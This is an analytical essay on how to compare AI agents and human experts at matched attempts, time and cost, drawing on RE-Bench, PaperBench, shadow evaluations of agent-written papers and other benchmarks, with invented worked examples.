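# Comparing AI and Human Performance at Matched Time and Cost

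## What can be held equal between people and AI systems

Comparisons of AI and human performance give the same tasks to an AI system and to people and score both by the same rule. The people's measured result is the human baseline. When the task is to label a picture or answer one exam question, there is little else to decide, because neither side gains much from a bigger budget of time or money. The budget matters more for agents, which are AI models inside software that lets them use tools and take many steps by themselves. An agent can work on a task for five minutes or five days, alone or as one of a hundred copies, and its score tends to depend on both choices. A person's score depends on time too, so "better than humans" is an incomplete claim without a stated budget. Human baselines have also received less care than they need. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found in *A framework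 for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning had no agreed framework for measuring human performance.

*VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of long web searches, shows how much a time limit can affect human performance. It puts human performance close to 100% because human annotators supplied the correct answers. That figure is somewhat doubtful, since such an answer key proves only that somebody eventually found each answer. Five other people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, attempted ten tasks sampled from each difficulty level, with 12 minutes per task, roughly what the agents take. They completed none. Five people is a small group, but the sample is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

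### Attempts, time and money

Matching means choosing what people and AI systems get in equal amounts: attempts, time or money.

An attempt is one independent try at a task, ending in a submission or a failure. Allowing each side one attempt doesn't equalize the work that goes into it, and studies depart from this rule in small but important ways. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where models build AI agents for a simulated business user, two people worked on each task under a soft four-hour limit. The study compared each person's single attempt with the mean of three successful builds by the model, so a failed build would not have counted in the model's average. The people could also use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were compared with. Neither side did consistently better, but the comparison was with people who had AI help.

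Time can be measured as elapsed time or total labour time. Elapsed time runs from start to finish, however many people or copies are working. Total labour time is the working time summed over all attempts, people or copies. The two are equal for one person working alone but differ when copies run in parallel. For example, sixteen copies of an agent that each work for half an hour take half an hour of elapsed time and eight hours of total labour time. A company waiting for an urgent repair cares about elapsed time, whereas total labour time is a better measure of how much work the answer took.

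An agent's elapsed time also depends on how fast its provider's machines generate tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports timings of agents at ordinary computer tasks, and the comparison of their speeds changed when each model's actual generation time was replaced with the time it would take at a common rate of 100 tokens a second. Faster servers would similarly improve an agent's time relative to a person's without making the agent any better at the task.

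Even when the total budget is equal, how it is divided can affect the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, with a question counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, splitting added less than 3 percentage points, and three of the six models did worse.

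Holding cost equal puts hours, copies of an AI system and computing on one scale, so it is the natural choice for anyone deciding whom or what to pay. It is probably also the least stable basis for comparison, because wages differ between people and model prices change.

### Score curves and where they cross

Whichever matching a study uses, a single budget gives only one point on the score curve s(x), the score reached with budget x in hours or dollars. The person and the agent each have their own curve, and the shapes vary a great deal. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write tasks for another model, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, over the same 24 assignments. The extra time mostly improved difficulty calibration, because agents have to run the other model on a draft task to learn how hard it is, then adjust the task. Two points on a curve may measure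 different abilities, such as producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step. For this reason, *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents budgets of 4, 10 and 20 minutes.

On other benchmarks, a larger token budget barely raises scores. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores rose by about 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though results varied widely between models. They compare testing a model at a single tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, which seems fair for FrontierMath but less so for HealthBench.

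A score curve can fall as the time budget grows. In an astronomy task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents without background information did worse with a longer budget. Their mean R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and anything below zero is worse than guessing the average, went from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents given a description of the task's interface scored higher with the extra time. Curves that only rise often do so because they record the best answer so far. McFadyen and colleagues score runs this way, and they note that on HealthBench models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

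The curves of score against budget for a person and an agent cross at the budget where their scores are equal. If the agent leads below that budget and the person leads above it, a study with a budget below the crossing and one with a budget above it will reach opposite conclusions, and both will be right. If the curves never cross, one side leads at every budget. Measuring the budget in dollars instead of hours can create or remove a crossing, because each side's hours are multiplied by its own hourly price.

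### An invented example

On a hypothetical set of tasks, an agent's attempt takes half an hour, costs $10 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a person takes 8 hours, costs $1,200 and succeeds 70% of the time. If we assume for now that each of the agent's attempts fails independently with probability 0.8, then k attempts all fail with probability 0.8^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^k.

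| What both sides get | Agent's attempts | Agent's total labour time | Agent's bill | Agent succeeds | Person succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 0.5 hours | $10 | 20% | 70% |
| 8 hours of total labour time | 16 | 8 hours | $160 | 97% | 70% |
| $1,200 | 120 | 60 hours | $1,200 | almost always | 70% |

The agent passes the person's 70% on its sixth attempt, after three hours of work and at a cost of $60. If the two are matched on 8 hours of elapsed time instead, the result depends on how many copies of the agent may run at once. Ten copies could make 160 attempts in that time.

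When people and the agent get the same number of attempts, people stay ahead however many they get, but the size of their lead depends on what counts as success. With three attempts each, people succeed at least once 97% of the time, compared with 49% for the agent. People succeed on all three attempts 34% of the time, and the agent does so just under 1% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a separate formula for each measure, and a buyer who needs reliability should prefer the one that requires every attempt to succeed.

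### When attempts fail together

The 97% figure assumes that the agent's attempts at a task are independent. At the other extreme, suppose the agent always solves one task in five and never solves the rest. Its average is still 20%, but more attempts don't raise its score. The agent stays at 20% however the two are matched, and the person does better in every comparison.

Repeated tries can raise an AI system's score, but by less than its average solve rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The solve rates measured for each problem put that figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

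Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with an average success rate s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)^n, and reaches that limit only if the attempts are uncorrelated. They measure dependence by the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, which is 0 when attempts are independent and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. For Llama 3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, they estimate ρ between 0.41 and 0.61, nearly all of it because some problems are harder than others. When they compared separate sessions of one model on the same problems, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. The formula may therefore be accurate for a single task with a known success rate but inaccurate for a 20% average over many tasks, the kind of figure benchmarks usually report.

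The invented agent looks much weaker under this model. Bay and Yearick describe the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for rates between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β) and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that n attempts all fail is the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to n − 1. An average of 20% with ρ = 0.5 means α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 51% for 16 attempts and 67% for 120. The person's success rate of 70% is now higher than the agent's at equal total labour time and, narrowly, at equal money.

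The value ρ = 0.5 may not hold for an agent on day-long tasks. Iyengar's figures and Bay and Yearick's estimates both use the samples released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, so they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and it concerns small models doing mathematics. The direction of the error is certain, though, because uneven difficulty can only lower the agent's figure.

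### When nobody can tell which attempt is right

The 97% is the chance that at least one of the agent's sixteen answers is right. It is a success rate only if someone or something can identify the right answer, and choosing among the answers at random lowers the rate to 20%. The same assumption applies to best-of-k, the score of the best among k attempts, which is used where scores are continuous. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in formal language, but there may be nobody who can tell which of sixteen market analyses is right.

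Voting, which selects the most common answer from repeated attempts, works better when wrong answers differ from one another and right ones agree. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and the vote had settled by about 64 attempts. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, further attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* reports a similar gap. Right answers turned up for over 95% of problems, but voting and selection by a reward model (a second model that scores answers) levelled off before 100 attempts.

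An imperfect checker, such as a set of software tests that misses some bugs, falls between these two cases. Iyengar gives an exact formula for when the system submits a random one of the answers that the checker accepts. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and b the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. After N attempts the success rate is (a/b)(1 − (1 − b)^N), which can never exceed a/b. Suppose the invented agent again makes independent attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. Then a = 0.2 and b = 0.28, so the ceiling is 71%. The agent nearly reaches it after 16 attempts, and the other 104 that $1,200 would buy add almost nothing. Accepting one in ten wrong answers therefore reduces the agent's near-certain win to a tie with the person.

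Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling on real programming tasks and found that it limits weaker models more, because more of their accepted programs are wrong. When they included a penalty for submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

Feedback during the work also affects performance. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain reflects generous scoring, since a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Whether a comparison should allow such feedback depends on whether the job provides it.

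### What a human price may contain

The $1,200 for the person in the example could represent several quantities. It may be only pay for the hours worked, at $150 an hour, or it may also include overheads such as employer's taxes and benefits, equipment, management and the cost of finding the person. It may or may not cover the people who tried the task and failed, or the time of whoever reviews the work. A study may also use the fee it paid its participants, such as the $20 per annotation in VeriWeb, which may differ from what an employer would pay for the same work.

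The agent's price has the same gaps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as total cost, including failed attempts, recovery from errors and review, divided by the number of successes. Before any review, the agent costs $10/0.2 = $50 per success and the person $1,200/0.7, about $1,714. If each of the agent's attempts has to be checked and the person's work doesn't, the two are equal when a check costs about $333, a little over two hours at the person's own rate. Checks that long are plausible for half an hour of an agent's output in some kinds of work. Checking also adds to total labour time, and half an hour of it per attempt would double the 8 hours behind the agent's 97%.

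## Research engineering at equal hours: RE-Bench and PaperBench

Research engineering is the hands-on part of AI research. It includes writing code to train and test models, making that code faster, and running experiments with it. Two benchmarks, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), gave tasks of this kind to people and AI agents and recorded how their scores grew with time. In both studies, agents scored higher with short time budgets and people scored higher with long ones. The agents ran on models from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The studies still matter because few others have measured how both human and agent scores grow with time, and because the two studies define an hour differently.

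### RE-Bench

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, built RE-Bench from seven open-ended tasks. In each, the participant starts from working code and improves the result as far as possible. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another is to train GPT-2, an early language model, further so that it answers questions. Because the tasks measure success in different units, METR converts each result to a common scale, described in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The starting code scores 0, a baseline set by human experts scores 1, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Scores can exceed 1, and Epoch AI puts the theoretical maximum at 1.82 on average.

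Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, reports that more than 60 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. That is about ten attempts per task, and most of the experts can have made only one. According to the survey, the best agents, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts when both had 2 hours. With 8 hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

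The ratios between scores deserve less weight than the change in which side leads, because the ratios depend on the value given to the starting code. Suppose the starting code counts as 0, and an agent scores 0.4 on a task while a person scores 0.1. The ratio is four to one. If the starting code counted as 1, the same results would be 1.4 and 1.1, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The budget at which the two sides score equally on that task would not change.

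According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later METR paper that reuses these attempts, the experts had a fixed limit of eight hours, were told to get the highest score possible, and had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The agents' lead at 2 hours was therefore over people with AI tools, and those tools may explain some of the human lead at 32 hours.

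### What "32 hours" means

Stanford HAI's chart of RE-Bench results defines the time budget as "time limit per run x number of attempts" and plots the best score among those attempts. For people, a 32-hour budget therefore means the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours. For an agent limited to half an hour per run, it means the best result from 64 runs, each of which starts again from the original code.

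Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *PaperBench* that most RE-Bench tasks come with a scoring function that measures how good the current solution is. Picking the best of 64 runs therefore usually takes almost no effort.

The human result at 32 hours comes from taking the best of four experts' eight-hour attempts. One expert with 32 hours might do better than that by building on earlier work, or worse after starting from a bad idea. RE-Bench has no data on this, so its two-to-one figure isn't evidence that people have more stamina than agents.

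The 2-hour figure has a separate problem. The people's attempts lasted eight hours, so their 2-hour score presumably reflects their work a quarter of the way through. METR's review of ways to measure agents notes that someone who expects to work for a week proceeds differently from someone who expects to work for a day, and that ideally both sides should know their budget in advance. An expert with eight hours can spend the first two reading and planning. The agents' four-to-one lead is therefore probably larger than it would be over people who had been told to finish in two hours. The size of this effect is unclear, as METR also says.

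### How a ceiling makes the curves cross

A hypothetical example shows how taking the best of several attempts can make agent and expert scores cross. Suppose a half-hour agent run scores uniformly between 0 and 0.6, an expert's eight-hour attempt scores uniformly between 0 and 1, and all attempts are independent. The chance that k agent runs all score below x is (x/0.6)^k, so their expected best score is 0.6 × k/(k + 1). For n expert attempts, the expected best score is n/(n + 1).

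| Total labour time | Agent runs | Agent's expected best | Experts | Experts' expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 hours | 32 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 64 hours | 128 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.89 |

The agent is ahead of the experts at 8 hours but behind them at 16. Its first sixteen runs raise its score most of the way to 0.6, and the next hundred or so add only 0.03. The experts start with a lower score, but each additional expert has a real chance of beating the others.

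Making the agent faster barely changes this. If a run took fifteen minutes, the agent would fit 128 runs into 32 hours and still score only 0.60. Raising its ceiling matters much more. If runs scored between 0 and 0.9 at the original speed, the agent's expected best at 32 hours would be 0.89, and the experts wouldn't overtake it until 72 hours, when there are nine of them.

The crossing also depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If every expert scored 0.5, the best of four would also be 0.5, and the agent would lead in every row of the table. A human baseline of people with very different skills therefore looks better at 32 hours than a uniform group with the same average. The more than 60 experts behind RE-Bench probably did vary a good deal, which is realistic for hiring, but their best-of-four score doesn't measure the ability of a typical expert.

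### Running all the copies at once

In the invented example, 64 copies of the agent working at once finish in half an hour with an expected best score of 0.59, while four experts working at once take eight hours to reach 0.80. After half an hour the experts have probably done little more than read the instructions, so the agents win easily when both groups have only that long.

At eight hours of elapsed time, which side scores higher depends on how many workers each may use. Sixty-four copies of the agent can make 1,024 runs in that time, and their expected best score is still just under 0.60. One expert scores lower than that, but two experts score higher, at 0.67. Running copies in parallel lets the agent reach a given score sooner but doesn't raise the highest score it can reach. Two experts are therefore the better choice for someone who can wait eight hours and pay them both, while agents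 are better for someone who needs a result within a few hours.

Each parallel copy that trains a model also needs its own processor, so running 64 copies for half an hour requires 64 times the hardware of running one. This seldom limits a large AI company, but a university group with one machine would have to run the copies one after another, which would take 32 hours.

All of this assumes that the copies work separately. Copies that exchange results may keep improving past the point where each would stall alone, because one can start where another stopped. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports such a case in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. Participants worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct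 answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings as they went closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

Two people working a 40-hour week put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total labour time. The costs were closer, and would be equal if a researcher cost $225 an hour, leaving aside any computing the researchers used. The difference in elapsed time may have been small, since ten agents would have needed 80 hours, but the essay doesn't give the number of agents. The result would be more informative with a score for the agents after their first 80 hours. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells.

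### Improvements out of reach

The performance curves of people and agents can also cross without luck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) shows this with a model that has no randomness, in which the possible improvements to a piece of code are like apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the low ones, a share λ of the total. With budget x, the agent finds λ(1 − e^(−ax)) of the apples and the person finds 1 − e^(−hx), where a and h are their picking rates.

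With λ = 0.6, a = 1 per hour and h = 0.1 per hour (also invented numbers), the agent has found 52% of the improvements after 2 hours and the person 18%. The figures are 60% and 55% after 8 hours, and 60% and 96% after 32. The person overtakes the agent at 9.2 hours. Doubling the agent's speed moves that point by less than a minute, while raising λ to 0.9 moves it to 23 hours. Cunningham and Shetty see curves of roughly this shape in RE-Bench. The model also explains why the work of several agents doesn't add up as people's work does. A second run of the same agent can reach only the improvements the first could, so even if one agent is worth a week of a person's work, two are not worth two weeks.

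In the model, a buyer who can use both does best by running the agent until its next hour would find no more improvements than an hour of the person's work, then switching to the person. With the numbers above, the switch comes after 2.6 hours. An 8-hour budget split this way finds 74% of the improvements, compared with the 60% and 55% that the two would find alone. The calculation assumes that an hour of each costs the same and that the person can continue from the agent's code without first spending time to understand it. The second assumption seems generous, but the split would still find more than either would alone if the person lost an hour this way.

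The lottery and apple tree examples differ in what happens when one expert keeps working. In the lottery, an expert's attempt is a single draw, so only adding more experts helps. With the apple tree, the same expert keeps finding improvements. RE-Bench results don't show which example fits better because attempts stopped at eight hours, but PaperBench let some people continue.

### PaperBench

OpenAI built PaperBench to test whether agents can replicate AI research. The participant receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, without the authors' code, and has to write a program that reproduces the paper's results. For each paper, OpenAI and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric that breaks the job into small requirements, 8,316 across all 20 papers. Participants never see the rubric. The score is the weighted share of requirements that the submission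 meets. A language model grades the submissions, and in a test against human graders it reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean no mistakes.

The human baseline came from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. OpenAI chose them by CV and a technical test. They worked on 4 of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts per paper, and each person got the papers they felt most confident about. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours, including hours when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, OpenAI graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

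The agent was o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, which ran for 36 hours in software that kept it from stopping early. Starace and colleagues graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. o1 led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human attempt reached 48 hours (the fourth ended at 24), people scored 41.4% and o1 26.6%. Over all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4% with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% in a longer run, apparently the 36-hour one, so tripling the time added less than 2 points.

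The scoring may partly explain the AI's early lead on PaperBench. Submissions earn credit for code that looks correct as well as for results that match the paper, and Starace and colleagues describe o1 as good at writing a lot of code quickly. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper. But agents also led early on RE-Bench, where nobody gets credit until the result improves, so partial credit can't be the whole explanation.

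The human lead at the end comes from continued work by one person, which RE-Bench could not show. However, the comparison covers only three papers, and the two sides were scored differently. The human curve follows the best of three attempts, whereas o1's figure appears to be the average of three runs. If scores are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, the best of three is on average 1.5 times the mean, and the human score of 41.4 is about 1.5 times o1's 26.6. Selecting the best attempt could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, since we don't know that the human scores were spread so widely.

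The 48 hours also leave out the work of two other people, who spent a week on the same paper. Spread evenly over four weeks, 48 hours is 12 hours a week. If the two others also worked 12 hours that week, the result took 72 hours of labour in total. The difference in elapsed time is even larger. At 12 hours a week, the 24-hour mark came after two weeks, whereas o1 finished its 36 hours in a day and a half. Matching on elapsed time would therefore extend o1's lead from a day to about two weeks. People would eventually overtake o1 either way, because it had stopped improving.

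A comparison at equal cost would favour running the AI several times and keeping its best result. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper costs $400 and grading it costs $66, excluding the processor. At the $150 an hour used in the earlier hypothetical example, 48 hours of a person's time cost $7,200, enough for 15 graded runs. To match the human score, the best of these would have to score about 15 points above o1's average, and whether it would depends on how much o1's runs vary on a single paper. Choosing the best run would also require the hidden rubric, which took weeks to write. A laboratory that wanted to choose this way among replications of a new paper would first have to write a rubric for it.

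PaperBench Code-Dev, a simpler version of the benchmark, grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it. On this version o1 scored 43.4%, which isn't comparable with the human score of 41.4% because the human score also depended on whether the code ran and reproduced the paper's results.

### Later models

According to Epoch AI, the best score on RE-Bench rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025, above the human experts' baseline of 1. Gemini 3 Pro achieved the newer score, which covers five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI gives no time budget for that score, so we can't compare it with the earlier results at equal hours or tell whether people would still lead at 32 hours. Epoch AI also warns that RE-Bench's tasks are unusually clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, and that a high score doesn't imply that AI research can be automated.

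Anthropic reports a much larger change on its own task. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

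The essay gives a time for the person but doesn't state how long the models worked or how much computing they used, so the comparison can't show who would win at equal hours or equal cost. Anthropic also cautions against relying on the number 52, because the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

Even so, the gap is hard to dismiss. A 4-fold speed-up in four to eight hours is one doubling every two to four hours. At that pace, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52-fold, and later doublings are usually harder than the first. If people can match Mythos Preview on this task given equal time, they probably need well over a working day to do it, and nobody has measured human performance on the task for that long.

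Other recent tests set a longer time limit for the human comparison, but still only one. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's report that the model succeeded on two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. METR describes the same format in the report on Claude Opus 5, where the model passes if it beats a person's score after 8 or 40 hours. These tests don't measure what a person would score with twice the time.

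In July 2026 METR still described agents as ahead of people on low budgets and behind on high ones. Its examples, RE-Bench and PaperBench, are old evidence for a claim about current agents, but its own tests with 2026 models also found budgets at which the two cross. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement the expenditure horizon. It expects the pattern to end at some point, leaving no crossing to measure. Estimates of how far agents have come are imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could add about a week of professional work to well-optimised code, and in another that they could add around a month.

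Time limits based on older models' plateaus can also miss later gains by newer models. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its agents to one hour on PaperBench Code-Dev because the original study had found little improvement after that. The limit saves money, but it excludes any progress an agent would make in a second hour. Agents that keep improving for that long may now be common. McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR quotes, attribute the gains between model generations mainly to better reliability and the ability to do harder tasks, and less to efficiency. In the invented example, that corresponds to raising the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.9, which moved the crossing from 16 hours to 72. Eight-hour human attempts were long enough to find the crossing in 2024 but are probably too short for current models.

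## Research papers written by agents with days to spend

A higher limit on time or money can change an agent's score only if the agent uses the extra time or money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents six days and thousands of dollars each to write a research paper. Both agents finished after spending less than half of their budget for model calls.

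In a shadow evaluation, as Kirgis and colleagues call the method, an agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question. But they know that an AI system wrote the paper they're grading, and they may prefer their own approach.

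### Two questions and two rejections

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was whether the "personas" of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about models that make predictions from a table of examples without further training. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differs from the examples, so the task was to design an alarm that detects these drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

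The agents were instances of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, software that works with models from different companies. Each agent had 120 hours and later 24 more, $3,000 for calls to the model, and credits for renting graphics processors. The original authors helped set these limits at a level they considered sufficient for the question. The study doesn't give the dollar value of the credits, so the agents' full cost is unknown.

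The personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The reviewer of the personas paper objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that there were few training texts. The tables agent tried several signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented machines by themselves, and people had to step in for only one software bug.

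### Budget offered and budget used

The agents each had $3,000 to spend. The personas agent used just over $1,000 and the tables agent about $1,200. Both could check their remaining time and money at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

The cost of more work doesn't explain why the agents stopped early. The goal was a publishable paper, their own reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and they had no other use for the money.

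Elapsed time is also a poor guide to how long an agent worked on the question. The tables agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and did not change direction in the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline. It spent much of that time on ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

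An agent may not use its whole budget, which affects how to read a score curve. Suppose an agent with budget x stops after using u(x), and let s be its score as a function of the budget it uses. A study that plots scores against the budget offered then shows s(u(x)) instead of s(x). Once u stops growing, the plotted curve is flat even if s would have kept rising. A plateau can therefore mean that the agent has reached the limit of its ability or that it stopped early.

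*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a plateau that the agent might have avoided by using more of its budget. With standard agent software, Gemini 2.5 Pro never scored above 30.7% on a set of web search questions, even with budgets above 30 tool calls, and it rarely opened a web page. With software that tracks the budget, the same model scored 29.8% with a budget of 3 tool calls and 37.4% with 200. That software also checks answers, so better use of the budget may not explain the whole gain.

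Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The other model had the same limits but used about $1,200 over six days, so a comparison between the two matches the time and money they were offered but not the amounts they used.

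### What the human papers took

The original authors worked on their papers for months, and their training runs used far more processor time than the agents' did. Nobody recorded the authors' hours, so the study can't be used to compare people and agents given equal time. The people probably spent much more time than the agents. The personas paper has seven authors and the tables paper has four, and even two months of full-time work by one person would be about 350 hours, or $52,500 at the $150 an hour used in earlier examples. But the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

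Giving people and agents equal money would be a very different test. At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of a researcher's work, and the $1,200 that the tables agent used buys 8 hours. Few researchers could produce a publishable paper in 20 hours, so even leaving processor costs aside, people might well fail this test too.

The rejections therefore compare the agents with a fixed standard, the quality expected at a leading conference, not with people on the same budget. The human papers may not have met that standard either, because they were submissions rather than accepted papers.

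Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. The results from the extra 24 hours give this some support. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed, and both final papers were still rejected.

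But the agents left budget unspent, so we don't know what they would have achieved by using it. In earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents finished within a few days and wrote worse papers, so more computing per step did help. The evidence also comes from only two papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, published by AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that the team is known for a particular position on self-improving AI and that this could influence how they do the research. The team plans further runs with newer models.

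### When the time limit cuts work short

*AutoDataBench*, where agents write training tasks for another model, shows how much a time limit can matter when agents reach it. With a 45-minute limit, Kimi K3 used an average of 45.7 minutes per session. Raising the limit to 180 minutes lifted its overall score from 0.184 to 0.541 and changed the order of its results on the three task suites.

| Suite | Score with 45 minutes | Score with 180 minutes |
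|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench (software and terminal work) | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Kimi K3 appears to be best at office workflows when given 45 minutes, but at 180 minutes it is best at scientific computing, where its score more than tripled. A task counts only if another model solves it sometimes but not always. Agents spent most of a session reading records of that model's earlier attempts and left the test runs that check this requirement to the final minutes, often without finishing them. A short limit therefore mainly lowers scores on work that needs slow tests, even if the agent would do that work well with more time.

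The longer sessions also used the model's maximum reasoning effort, so it is uncertain how much the extra time raised scores. *AutoDataBench* therefore claims only that scores rose.

The longer limit triples the score per attempt, but this gain also disappears when the two limits are compared at equal cost. Each session delivers one task and costs $2.23 under the short limit and $7.62 under the long one. Once failed sessions are included, a usable task costs $11.88 and $12.62 respectively. Spending $7.62 on short sessions would therefore yield 0.64 usable tasks on average, compared with 0.60 from one long session.

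*AutoDataBench* has no human baseline, so its results can't show whether agents or people write better tasks. But they do show that the answer could easily depend on the limit. If people scored 0.4, for example, they would beat Kimi K3 under the short limit and lose to it under the long one.

### Getting agents to continue

The simplest remedy for early stopping is to tell the agent to continue. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents have ten hours and one graphics processor to improve small language models by training them further. According to a note on its public leaderboard, quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time ran out. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, no human interaction is permitted.

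A bare prompt to continue contains no advice about the task, so it is arguably consistent with the purpose of that rule. But the agent learns from it that time remains and that someone wants more work, which an agent working alone would have to judge for itself. If other models on the leaderboard stopped early without such a prompt, the comparison favours GPT-5.5.

Some prompts give more help than this. When GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with budget left in the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, the software had another copy of the model review the paper and then passed the review back. This combines a push to continue with feedback on the work. The two should be treated separately because McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission raised scores much more when models learned whether their answers were right.

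Prompts to continue can also fail. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents tried to speed up code for a graphics processor, with a budget of a billion tokens. They used all of it, but the last improvement came at 231 million. After that, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts and restarts. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, they used no tools.

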